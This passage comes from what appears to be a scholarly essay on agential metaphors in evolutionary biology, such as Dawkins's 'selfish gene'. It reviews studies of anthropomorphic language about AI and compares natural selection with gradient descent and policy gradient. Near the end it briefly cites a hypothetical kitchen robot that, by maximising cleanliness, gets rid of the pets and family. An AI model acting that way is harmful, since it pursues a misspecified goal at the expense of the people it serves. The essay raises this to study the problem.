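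One of his arguments is that Dawkins says genes *are* replicators rather than comparing them to replicators. This isn't convincing, since a zoologist who says whales are mammals is not using a metaphor. If a replicator is anything that gets copied, then DNA is literally a replicator.

But Bond is right that a word can direct attention even when it is literal. He mentions experiments in which biologists disabled genes known to be important in development and saw no effect on the organism, apparently because other genes compensated. A trait can therefore reappear in the next generation even when a gene that normally helps produce it is missing. He also mentions *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that can pass on a change to part of its outer layer. Dawkins could have called that pattern a replicator too, but a biologist who thought only of DNA as a replicator might never have looked for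 it.

**Strategy.** In ordinary speech, a strategy is a plan that somebody chooses. In John Maynard Smith's theory of evolutionary games, it is a rule of behaviour that an organism may inherit, and an *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that rare alternatives cannot displace. Let *E*(*S*, *T*) be the payoff to an animal with strategy *S* when it meets one with strategy *T*. Then *S* is stable if, for every alternative *T*, either

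*E*(*S*, *S*) > *E*(*T*, *S*), or *E*(*S*, *S*) = *E*(*T*, *S*) and *E*(*S*, *T*) > *E*(*T*, *T*).

We can test which of the grooming birds' strategies are stable. Against a cheat, another cheat gets 0, a grudger gets −1 and a sucker gets −5, so cheating is stable. Grudging is stable against cheats, because grudgers get 10 from each other and a cheat gets only 3 from a grudger. It is not quite stable against suckers, because grudgers and suckers all get 10 from each other.

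The definition doesn't refer to choice, and it can correct mistakes that come from imagining animals that choose. Suppose two animals meet over food worth 4 points. "Hawks" fight until one is injured. The winner gets the food and the injured one loses 6 points, so two hawks average −1 each. "Doves" never fight, so two doves average 2 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. An animal thinking aloud might decide to be a hawk among doves and a dove among hawks, and we might then expect the population to swing back and forth indefinitely. But if *h* is the frequency of hawks, hawks average 4 − 5*h* and doves average 2 − 2*h*. Hawks do better than doves when *h* is below two thirds and worse when it is above, so the population tends to settle at two thirds hawks. Bond notes that Dawkins himself warned about being misled by such soliloquies.

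"Strategy" is also a good example of the two-way influence that Black described. Biologists borrowed game theory from people who studied rational players, and their success with it changed those people's view of what a player had to be. Veit quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who says that Maynard Smith's work drew game theorists away from their increasingly elaborate definitions of rationality. If the theory could predict the behaviour of insects, which hardly think at all, rationality could not be so crucial to it.

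We can paraphrase "interest" in any particular case, such as when the mother's copy of a gene "wants" less growth. A general account of a gene's interests came only with Gardner and Welch's proof, almost forty years after Hamilton's imaginary gene.

Boyd's theory would lead us to expect roughly this history, in which a useful word came first and more exact accounts of it came later. Biologists could state each particular claim in terms of allele frequencies without settling which genes are altruistic, a question on which Gardner and Welch still disagree with Haig. "Interest" may have been constitutive as a general idea, but biologists could paraphrase the claims they made with it.

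### Does strategy talk belong to the theory?

Dawkins thought biologists could do without the language of strategies. Bond quotes him as saying that "you don't actually have to use ESS language, provided you think clearly enough", where ESS stands for evolutionarily stable strategy. Bond thinks this answer is incomplete, because biologists often use strategies to predict behaviour when they know nothing about the genes involved, and their success would seem miraculous if the language were only a convenience.

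But Bond also explains the success without a miracle. Selection has the same result as trying out clever and stupid moves and keeping only the clever ones, so we can often predict the outcome by asking what a clever player would do. This explanation is good, but it is literal. It uses inheritance and differences in reproduction to specify when the metaphor should work and when it should not. If we can explain the metaphor's success this way, we already have much of the paraphrase that a constitutive metaphor is supposed to lack.

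A better argument for strategy talk is that biologists would not have asked certain questions without it. The philosopher Margaret Boden wrote in 1981 that a purely physical and chemical approach might leave fruitful questions unasked. Bond goes further and claims that nobody could have recognised those questions as worth asking without strategy talk.

The history supports Boden more than Bond. Hamilton used algebra to compare the genetic effects of helping different relatives, and a reader who had never thought of a gene as having a point of view could have followed it. But he also wrote of a gene's point of view, and in the 1980s Haig and Westoby's question about what a father's copy would "want" led to a prediction about imprinted genes that experiments later confirmed. We cannot know whether biologists would have found the same thing without the metaphor, but it is reasonable to think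 they would have, though it would have taken longer.

Many specialists evidently think the language is worth keeping. Gardner, in *The strategic revolution*, examines how "cynical, strategic thinking" helped explain the sexual and social lives of animals. The biologist Arvid Ågren, in *Looking at genes through a human lens*, argues that thinking of genes in human terms can give us a new view of nature, as long as we do it rigorously. Their view is compatible with Dawkins's claim that biologists could always translate the language, since a method can be worth keeping even if a slower one gives the same answer.

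Veit reports that R. A. Wilson called agential language about evolution a "cognitive metaphor". Veit himself thinks Okasha has shown that it involves a way of modelling evolution as well as a way of talking. Okasha makes unity of purpose a condition for using the language, which supports Veit's view, since a mere figure of speech would hardly need a condition. But a way of modelling can also have a translation, as the definition of a stable strategy does.

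In *Dawkins and Latour*, Greif treats metaphor as part of the theory of the selfish gene. He compares it with the sociologist Bruno Latour's theory that things as well as people can act, and says that both use metaphor to redescribe where purposes and meanings come from. If that is the aim, translating the theory into allele frequencies would leave out its whole point. This may fairly describe Dawkins's wider ambitions, but it doesn't fit Hamilton's rule, which biologists can use without a view about where purpose comes from.

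Bond's conclusion is probably the most helpful. He borrows Dennett's idea that a pattern exists wherever we can describe something more briefly than by listing every detail. Instead of writing out 2, 4, 6, 8, for example, we can give the first number and say "add two". Talk of strategies might likewise succeed because it picks out real patterns in how organisms behave and reproduce. The gene-level and organism-level accounts could then both describe real patterns in the same deaths.

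This would explain how the language can be both useful and translatable. The full list of numbers contains all the information in the rule, but someone reading the list might not notice the rule. Similarly, a biologist with a complete record of every birth and death in a population might not see that two sets of genes were pulling a trait in opposite directions. On this view, gene-level strategy talk is mainly heuristic. Specialists use it to make discoveries, so it is more than pedagogical, but it isn't constitutive, because they can state those discoveries without it.

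Information is a better candidate for a constitutive metaphor in genetics. If biologists put a mouse gene involved in making eyes into a fruit fly, the fly can grow an extra eye, but it is a fly's eye, not a mouse's. Maynard Smith thought the gene sends a signal meaning "make an eye here" and found it "hard even to think about the problem" in any other way. The philosopher Kim Sterelny replied that this gene is better described as reading instructions than as sending them. Both knew roughly what the gene does but disagreed about which part of the comparison it matched. No such disagreement remains about "selfish", since both sides can give its technical definition.

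### How a metaphor's status changes

A metaphor can move from one of Boyd's categories to another. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, include Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system among analogies that figured in discovery. The comparison is pedagogical today because physicists have something better and can drop it, but it would have been harder to drop before they had a replacement.

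Metaphors can also become literal. When critics objected that Darwin's phrase "natural selection" suggested that nature chooses, he answered that it was a brief metaphor that everyone understood. He also hoped that naturalists' terms such as "affinity" and "relationship" would one day "cease to be metaphorical", and "relationship" has. Before biologists accepted common descent, calling two species related could be a figure of speech for their resemblance. Now it normally means that they share an ancestor, as cousins do. The word became literal because the comparison turned out to be true, without biologists having to give it an artificial definition.

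"Selfish" became a technical term only because biologists defined it as one. No discovery about genes could have made the everyday meaning true of them, so anyone who had not read the definition could still take the word in its everyday sense. A word is safer if it becomes literal because the comparison was correct than if it is merely redefined, since its old meaning no longer leads readers to a false conclusion.

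Bond points out that Boyd gives no clear way to recognise when scientists have finished explaining a metaphor, which makes it hard to say exactly when one has become literal. "Strategy" seems to have become literal, at least within evolutionary game theory, because its definition settles every case. "Interest" hasn't quite done so, as long as Haig's account and Gardner and Welch's can lead to opposite answers.

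### Replacing a metaphor

If a metaphor used for teaching misleads people, we can replace it without changing the research. Had biologists accepted Midgley's proposal to write "competitive" for "selfish", they would have had to change some titles, but Hamilton's rule would have stayed the same.

Biologists would lose more by giving up "strategy" or "interest". They could write "inherited rule of behaviour" and "direction in which selection on these copies would change the trait" instead, and all their results would still hold. But the new phrases would make it less natural to ask whether genes might form alliances or police one another. Anyone replacing the old words would do well to list the questions those words have prompted and check that people using the new ones would still think to ask them.

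Replacing a constitutive term changes what scientists study, and this can be a good reason to replace it. In 1983 the geneticist Richard Lewontin objected to the metaphor of development as the unfolding of a form latent in the genes. Niche Construction's *Moving away from misleading metaphors* quotes his complaint that such metaphors "keep us locked into a rigid framework of thought". Supporters of developmental systems theory prefer to say that each organism is constructed again from many resources. This description treats an embryo's temperature and its mother's behaviour as some of the materials of development, rather than only as conditions that allow the embryo to unfold, so biologists have a reason to find out what each contributes.

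Something similar would happen if biologists gave up "replicator" and spoke only of reproduction, even though "replicator" is not a metaphor when applied to DNA. They could then count the breeder's tall animals as a full case of evolution by selection without first looking for anything that had been copied. They would also have less reason to ask about the accuracy of copying, which Dawkins considered essential to lasting adaptation. Whether this would be an improvement depends on how much inheritance works without copying, which biologists would have to learn by studying organisms.

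## What readers take from agential language

Midgley thought readers would, out of habit, take "selfish" in its ordinary sense however it was defined, and Dawkins thought lay readers coped with the definition well enough. Neither had tested this. Psychologists have since run experiments on agential language about animals and, more recently, AI, and some of the results bear on the disagreement.

Readers of *The Selfish Gene* could misunderstand evolution, for example by supposing that traits appear because a gene or an animal wants them. They could also misunderstand people, for example by concluding that parents do not really love their children. A reader could easily make one mistake without the other, so we can learn little about the second from evidence about the first.

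### Stories about what animals want

In *Anthropomorphizing Science* (2013), Legare, Lane and Evans told 88 children aged 5 to 12 stories about how animals had changed. One kind of story mentioned what the animals needed to survive, another what they wanted or thought, and a third described natural selection accurately. Made-up examples of the three would be that some birds needed longer beaks, that they wanted longer beaks, and that birds with longer beaks found more food and left more young.

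The children who heard stories about wants were the least likely to interpret the change in a scientifically accurate way. Stories about needs worked about as well as stories about natural selection. This gives Midgley some support, since words for mental states hindered understanding. It also suggests that some kinds of purposive language are less harmful than others.

But the stories were about animals, and a child can sensibly believe that a bird wants something. The study by Legare and colleagues therefore tested a case like Dawkins's "selfish elephant", where he too expected agential language to mislead.

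The good result for talk of needs is surprising, because thinking about needs is also a common source of error. Emmons and colleagues (2017) explain that people prefer purpose-based explanations from an early age, which may lead them to think that an adaptation changes every member of a species in response to a need. A child who hears that the birds needed longer beaks learns that beak length affected survival, but still has to learn that no bird's beak grew because of the need. Legare and colleagues suggest that talk of needs might be a first step towards the correct explanation. That is plausible for a five-year-old, but a biology student who still thinks that adaptations arise because they are needed has misunderstood natural selection.

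### Mistakes that come before the metaphor

Adults make these mistakes too. Kelemen (2012) calls natural selection one of the most widely misunderstood ideas in contemporary science, and notes that misconceptions persist among undergraduates and even among many people trained to teach it. Kelemen and colleagues (2014) add that students improve only modestly after instruction, which is sometimes extensive.

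This research partly supports Midgley. If a whole course often fails to correct the idea that animals change because they need to, a definition on page 4 of a popular book probably won't replace the familiar meaning of "selfish". But the same research shows that the mistakes begin in early childhood, before anyone reads Dawkins, so we cannot blame them on his metaphor. *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation* (2016) lists ambiguous or misleading textbook language as just one of several obstacles, along with the belief that evolution threatens religion.

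*The Selfish Gene* may even reduce mistakes of this kind. Students who think that every giraffe's neck grew longer because giraffes needed it have not grasped that selection works on differences between individuals. The book might correct them by repeatedly comparing how many copies two alleles leave, even if it calls the more successful one selfish.

### Conclusions about people

Midgley cared more about what readers would conclude about themselves. In 2003 Sarah Brem, Michael Ranney and Jennifer Schindel reported that college students expected belief in evolution to make people more selfish and to weaken their sense of purpose and of control over their lives. Both students who accepted evolution and those who rejected it expected this. These expectations are close to the conclusions Midgley feared, but the students were talking about evolution in general, and a survey cannot show whether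 they got the idea from a metaphor, a sermon or their own reasoning.

Her worry about fatalism overlaps with what psychologists call *genetic essentialism*, the tendency to treat genes as fixing a person's nature. In 2006 Ilan Dar-Nimrod and Steven Heine had women read an essay about sex differences in mathematics and then take a mathematics test. Those who read that the differences were genetic did worse than those who read that they came from experience. If that result is reliable, a claim about genes can affect people's behavior within the hour. But the essays made different claims about causes, and those claims can be made without calling genes selfish. The experiment therefore shows a danger in claims about genes, but doesn't test whether agential language adds to it.

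None of these studies used the phrase "selfish gene". They make Midgley's fears more credible, but they don't show that the word "selfish" causes the effects she feared.

### Beasts and viruses

In 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested how a metaphor affects readers by changing only the metaphor in a short text about rising crime in an imaginary city. When the text described crime as a beast, more than 70% of readers recommended measures such as more policing. Only about 55% did when it described crime as a virus, and more readers suggested social reforms.

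In 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four similar experiments and found that the choice of metaphor made no difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that public opinion about crime had shifted in the meantime. They revised the list of policies readers could choose from and reported the effect again. The effect may be real, but if it depends this much on how the question is asked, we should not expect one word in a book to transform a reader's view of human nature.

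### AI described with and without a mind

The closest tests of Midgley's claim come from research on AI, where researchers have written the same text with and without agential language. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave American adults seven or eight pages of articles about either the large language models behind chatbots or the recommendation systems that shops and video sites use. The agential version states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers compared how much the answers changed with each version.

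The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five, and there was weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers.

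Hou and colleagues also tested whether half an hour of reading could change such opinions at all, by giving a fifth group articles that warned of catastrophic dangers from AI. These 97 readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence by a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the results are if there was a change than if there was none. It was about 147,000 for the first shift and 37 for the second. So the alarming claims changed readers' opinions, while differences in wording alone hardly did.

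People who read the warnings also seemed to use more agential language when they later described a conversation with a chatbot in their own words. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence, but they report a Bayes factor of only 2.7 and call a similar value weak in the next paragraph.

The experiment included 815 people, which is enough to rule out large immediate effects but not small ones. It is also a limited test of Midgley's argument, because by 2026 American adults had read and heard for years that AI systems think, learn and hallucinate. A few pages of either careful prose or the usual language may do little to change a habit formed over years. Midgley claimed that habit is strong, so she could accept the result and say that both groups already had the habit. Hou and colleagues also say that gradual exposure might have effects that a single session would miss.

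The results for trust are similar. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people pairs of imaginary products, one described in agential language and the other without it, and asked which they would trust. When people chose for themselves, they preferred the agential description 2,544 times (51%) and the other 2,441 times (49%), a difference that could easily be chance. They tended to prefer agential descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, and in the first of the two studies they preferred the plainer descriptions of drones. With so many comparisons, a few such differences would probably arise by chance, though it is plausible that people like agential language more for assistants than for drones.

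### When the comparison is the message

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did find an effect on beliefs. Their 470 participants, who had no specialist knowledge, watched either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities.

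| Average rating | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the first three averages by about half a point or less. Its viewers still mostly denied that language models have emotional capacities, and did not start to think that a program gets tired. But the effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video had mentioned. Viewers had extended the comparison on their own, much as Black said people do with a metaphor. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a new sample nine months later.

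The videos differed in content as well as vocabulary. The companion video presented language models as potential social partners with intentions, while the machine video explained how they produce text. This probably explains much of the difference from Hou's results. People seem to pay more attention to being told that a thing is like a person than to whether a sentence says "behave" or "exhibit patterns".

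*The Selfish Gene* contains both kinds of language. A phrase such as "the gene's own selfish ends" uses agential wording in passing while describing something else, whereas "we are born selfish" is a direct claim about people. If readers respond to agential language about genes as they do to agential language about AI, the second phrase probably misled more people than the first, and Dawkins was right to ask readers to delete it.

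Beliefs also affected behaviour less than one might fear. In Chen's second study, 604 people answered factual questions with help from an imaginary language model called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong or self-contradictory. People agreed with Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. The machine video did make people more careful about self-contradictory answers. Its viewers agreed with 57% of them, compared with 62% across all the groups. And people who had seen the companion video rated systems like Theta lower on cognitive capacities if they had first worked through its answers. Direct experience can evidently correct some of what a metaphor suggests. This helps with chatbots but not much with genes, because people can't interact with genes in the same way.

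### Who gets the blame

Critics of agential language about AI worry most about responsibility. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility seem more ambiguous than saying a company configured, tested and deployed the system. This is a reasonable concern, but Hou's experiment did not support it. Participants read about a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer and the AI by how responsible they were. For both technologies, the evidence favoured the view that wording had no effect on how participants ranked the developer.

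That test may have been too easy, because asking people to rank the developer reminds them that there is one. A newspaper reader who learns only that "the algorithm rejected her application" gets no such reminder. It would be better to ask people an open question about who should answer for the harm and count how many mention a company.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports much larger differences. Participants blamed the human more than the AI when the AI had little agency, and blamed the AI more when it had a medium amount. The difference between human and AI explained 48% of the relevant variation in blame in the first case and 28% in the second. But "agency" here seems to cover what the AI does in the story as well as how the story describes it, and it is reasonable to blame a person less for something a machine did largely unsupervised.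 The result would be evidence of a misleading metaphor only if people shifted the blame when nothing but the wording had changed.

### Specialists

Nearly all of these experiments tested children, students or the general public. Midgley also claimed that agential language sometimes misleads the biologists who use it, and an experiment on novices cannot show this.

Some evidence suggests that scientific training suppresses purpose-based thinking without removing it. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked university scientists to judge statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". The scientists accepted fewer of the false statements than other people did, but they accepted more when they had to answer quickly than when they had time. They were physical scientists, and nobody had primed them with a metaphor, so the study shows only that experts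 can fall back on an old habit. The habit also showed more under time pressure, which a biologist who spends an afternoon checking an equation does not face.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) report in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that AI experts also slip into intentional language, and so assume the understanding or agency in dispute. This is evidence about how experts write, but it does not show that the language makes them worse at predicting a system's behaviour.

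The case of Blake Lemoine also supports Midgley less than it seems to. In 2022 Lemoine, who worked with the language model LaMDA at Google, said publicly that he thought it was sentient. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2022) treats such claims as part of a wider habit of describing language models in human terms. But Lemoine had held long conversations with LaMDA and said his opinion rested on his religious beliefs, so a stricter vocabulary in research papers might not have changed his mind.

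### Advice on wording

Several writers have nonetheless published advice on how to describe AI. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Emily Bender and Nanna Inie recommend rephrasing agential descriptions even when the result feels awkward, because people learn patterns of language from each other and phrasing that sounds odd now may become normal. They also call framing an "exceptionally powerful cognitive device", which is hard to reconcile with their own 2024 finding of 51%.

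But their advice does not depend on that claim. A description can be inaccurate even if reading it changes nobody's opinion. Hou and colleagues rewrote a sentence about "smart engines" to describe algorithms that companies use to influence what people buy. The new sentence is better because it identifies who is doing the influencing, which the old one left out.

Freire and colleagues recommend calibrated descriptions of specific capacities. For example, a writer could say which examination a system passed and how often it was wrong, instead of saying that it understands medicine. They also point out that even a harmless verb such as "says" presents its subject as an agent. It would be hard to write about chatbots without that verb, and these experiments provide little sign that readers need protection from it. Midgley's list of precautions was more practical because she concentrated on emotive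 words and statements that readers could take as remarks about human nature.

Her deepest worry also has a counterpart in AI. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that people who get used to talking about language models may begin to think of human beings as language models that merely predict the next word. He says there is no direct evidence for this yet. Hou and colleagues could not have detected it, since they asked people what they thought of AI, not of other people.

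### Settling the argument about "selfish"

The evidence on ordinary readers is fairly favorable to Dawkins. When the facts stay the same, agential wording has had small or undetectable effects on what adults believe about AI, at least in the short run. Midgley was right that people extend a comparison beyond what its author tells them, and that explicit teaching often fails to displace an intuitive idea. Her stronger claim, that even readers who know the definition of "selfish" will slip back into its familiar meaning, is still a guess, as is Dawkins's claim that lay readers had little trouble.

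An experiment could test both by giving adults who have not read *The Selfish Gene* one of four versions of a chapter on maternal care. The first would use "selfish" and define it at the start. The second would use it for a few pages before defining it, as Dawkins did. The third would use "competitive" instead, and the fourth would describe only changes in allele frequency. All four would contain the same facts, and none would include a sentence like "we are born selfish".

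Readers would then define "selfish" or "competitive" as the chapter used it and work out whether an allele would spread in a new example. They would also answer questions about whether people ever act from unselfish motives and whether they can change, and answer those questions again a month later. If Midgley is right, the first group should be more cynical about people than the fourth, even among readers who remember the definition correctly. If only the second group is more cynical, the problem lies in where Dawkins put the definition. If no group differs from the others, Dawkins was right about lay readers.

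The effect could well be small, so the experiment would have to be large. It would need about 390 people in each of four groups, or nearly 1,600 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. That is about twice as many people as Hou and colleagues had, but a psychology department could run a study of that size.

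Specialists would need a harder test, because they already know that genes have no motives. Evolutionary biologists could predict the outcome of cases in which the agential story sounds right but counting copies of the allele gives the opposite result, such as the care allele whose carriers produce fewer young and don't guard them well enough to make up for it. Half the biologists would read each case in agential language and half in terms of frequencies, with a time limit. If the first group made more mistakes, Midgley would be right that the language can mislead the people who use it professionally. That group might instead make fewer, since Hamilton and Haig evidently found the language helpful.

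## Natural selection and gradient descent described as agents

*Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, a review of a 2025 book about the dangers of AI, says, "Evolution tried to get us to have a bunch of kids". People also say that gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, "looks for the simplest solution". Both descriptions treat a whole process as an agent. Okasha calls this type 2 agential thinking and advises biologists to give it up.

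The sentence about evolution is easy to translate. Some of our ancestors carried alleles that led them to leave more surviving young, so those alleles became more common. This translation contains no attempt or instruction, so a couple who decide against having children have not disobeyed anything. The sentence about gradient descent is harder to translate because the translation depends on what happens in training.

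### What training does

In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) compares machine learning to fitting a line through points on a graph. Somebody collects examples, such as pictures labelled "cat" or "dog". A neural network is a formula that turns a picture into an answer using many adjustable numbers called parameters. A cost function, or *loss*, measures how far the answers are from the labels. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, and a separate set of examples then shows whether the network also works on new pictures.

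*Gradient descent* repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the error, without comparing one complete solution with another. For example, a formula with one parameter, θ, might give the answer 2θ when the correct answer is 6. If the error is (2θ − 6)² and θ starts at 1, the error is 16 and its slope is −16, so a larger θ would give a smaller error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope moves θ to 1.8, where the error is 5.76. The next step moves θ to 2.28, where the error is about 2.07.

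With more parameters, many different settings may fit the examples equally well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a maze in which every door happens to be red. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program scores each object by adding *a* if it is a door and *b* if it is red, and that the correct score for a door is 2. If nothing else in the maze is red, any *a* and *b* that add up to 2 give no error.

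Because *a* and *b* always occur together in this maze, each step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount, so where they end depends on where they start. If both start at 0, they end at 1 and 1. Of all the settings with no error, this one has the smallest sum of squares, a common measure of simplicity. If *a* starts at 3 and *b* at 0, they end at 2.5 and −0.5, where the sum of squares is 6.5 instead of 2. The first result depends on the starting values, so it doesn't show that gradient descent looked for the simplest solution.

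An accurate translation of the claim that gradient descent prefers simple solutions would be "on this problem, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the error-free setting with the smallest sum of squares." The translation specifies a problem, a starting point and a measure of simplicity, which the agential sentence leaves out. Someone who believed the agential sentence would expect a simple solution from any starting point. Large networks may well have a similar tendency, but researchers have to establish it for particular networks and measures of simplicity.

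### An equation that selection and learning share

The comparison between selection and learning is older than modern AI. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who described natural selection as a kind of reinforcement. In some cases the two processes follow exactly the same equation.

*Replicator dynamics* is a standard model of how the shares of different types in a population change. Each type has a payoff, which plays the part of fitness, and

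rate of change of a type's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff).

Suppose three types have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and payoffs of 1, 2 and 0. The average payoff is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.1. The first type's share therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.05, the second's at 0.27 and the third's at −0.22.

The three types can also be read as responses open to a single learner, with the shares as the probabilities of choosing them. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this reinterpretation the "population-policy equivalence". A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each response. In a *softmax* policy, every response has an adjustable score *s*, and its probability is *e*ˢ divided by the sum of *e*ˢ over all the responses.

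*Policy gradient* training changes the scores in the direction that raises the average reward. The ordinary version measures the size of a step by how much the scores change, while natural policy gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change. In the natural version, each response's score rises at a rate equal to that response's payoff. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probabilities then follow the replicator equation exactly.

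In the ordinary version, each score's rate of change is multiplied by the probability of its response. In the example, the scores change at −0.05, 0.27 and −0.22, and the average of these rates, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.012. Each probability's rate of change, shown in the last column below, is the probability times the difference between its score's rate and 0.012.

| Response | Probability | Payoff | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
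|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.031 |
| Second | 0.3 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.077 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0 | −0.22 | −0.046 |

Real training proceeds in separate steps. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the natural version of a step, which multiplies each probability by *e* raised to the step size times the payoff and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The care allele fits this rule too if we use the logarithms of the numbers of surviving young as payoffs, where carers left 2 and the others 1.5. With a step size of 1, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.2 / 1.55 and 1.35 / 1.55, or 12.9% and 87.1%, the same shares we found by counting young.

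The extra factor in the ordinary version can reverse the direction of change. Suppose the best response has a payoff of 3 but a probability of only 0.02, while the others have payoffs of 2 and 0 and probabilities of 0.68 and 0.3. Under natural policy gradient, the best response becomes more common, at a rate of about 0.032. Under ordinary policy gradient, it becomes slightly rarer, at a rate of about −0.002, because its score rises much more slowly than the second-best response's. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that with fixed payoffs every response except the best still disappears in the long run. Anyone who imagined training as an agent pursuing reward would probably not expect the best response to become rarer first.

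Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found that the extra factor matters in practice. They had a learner play a game that it wins by matching its opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. Under ordinary policy gradient, the learner adapted slowly to the switch because it had become unlikely to choose tails by then. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, the learner's shortfall compared with the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. Under a method equivalent to replicator dynamics in discrete steps, the shortfall was roughly constant however long the game lasted.

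### Where the likeness ends

The exact match requires a separate score for each response. In a neural network the responses depend on shared parameters, so a change that makes one response more likely may affect thousands of others. Computing a full natural gradient is also especially demanding for a large network, as Hennes and colleagues point out. Replicator dynamics is therefore at best a rough guide for a language model.

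A typical training run also changes one network repeatedly, with no population of reproducing networks, and the "shares" are probabilities inside that network. The care allele could spread only because carers had young that inherited it, whereas training makes a response more probable without any reproduction.

Natural selection and gradient descent also produce changes differently. Mutations occur whether or not they would help the organism, and selection can only make the helpful ones more common. Gradient descent uses the slope of the error to determine which way to move every parameter to reduce it. If every mother in a population neglects her young, selection cannot increase care until a care allele appears, while gradient descent can begin to increase care at once if a small parameter change in that direction would reduce the error.

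People choose the error measure that gradient descent reduces, but nobody decided that guarded young should survive more often than unguarded ones. Glukhov discusses a proposal that a kitchen robot could acquire perception, language and social skills just by maximising cleanliness. He objects that it might instead get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family, and concludes that people have to supply the missing constraints. Animal breeding is closer to AI training than natural selection is in this respect, because breeders choose what to reward and can change their minds.

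Even when copies of an AI agent reproduce, selection among them can have a different result from training on average reward. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, imagine copies that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations only the copies that chose the task reproduce, and in the other 20% only those that obeyed the rule. If every copy always chooses the task, they all die out the first time the rule matters. Their numbers grow fastest in the long run if 80% choose the task and 20% obey the rule, although a copy then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time on average. Policy gradient training on average reward would push the probability of choosing the task towards 1, because that choice succeeds 80% of the time.

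Selection and training give different results here because the copies all face the same bad generation, and a population that has fallen to zero cannot recover. It would be wrong to say that selection "wants" one thing and training another.

### Are language models "just next-token predictors"?

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the first stage of its training, gradient descent adjusts the model to predict the next token in existing text. Some people conclude that a language model is just a next-token predictor. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reject this conclusion in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* and compare it with the gene's-eye view.

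They begin with what things are for. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy when children played with it and its makers redesigned it for them. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but it is still a water displacer because its makers have not redesigned the basic product for lubrication. In their view, language models resemble Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

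Their second argument is that next-token prediction explains how a model assembles a sentence but not how the sentence comes to be grammatical and relevant. To explain that, we also need to know which relations between tokens the model has learned. They compare this to biology, where they think biologists have largely given up the gene's-eye view because genes alone cannot explain how genomes work together or how bodies develop. Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors gave both genes and organisms a role.

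The biological half of this comparison is uncertain. Sterelny and Kitcher defended gene-level explanations as one adequate account among others, and many biologists still use them. Grzankowski and colleagues also count selfish genetic elements against the gene's-eye view, because when these elements are present, selection acts on both genes and genomes. Presgraves and colleagues think the same elements justify the gene's-eye view.

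Grzankowski and colleagues say their comparison is more than superficial because reinforcement learning resembles evolution. The comparison fits next-token training, the first stage, less well than later training in which people rate complete answers. In next-token training, rival tokens for the same position in a sentence somewhat resemble rival alleles for the same place on a chromosome. But the error measure scores each prediction separately against the text, so no sentence succeeds or fails as a whole, and nothing corresponds to the organism. When people rate complete answers, a good rating can make all the tokens in an answer more probable.

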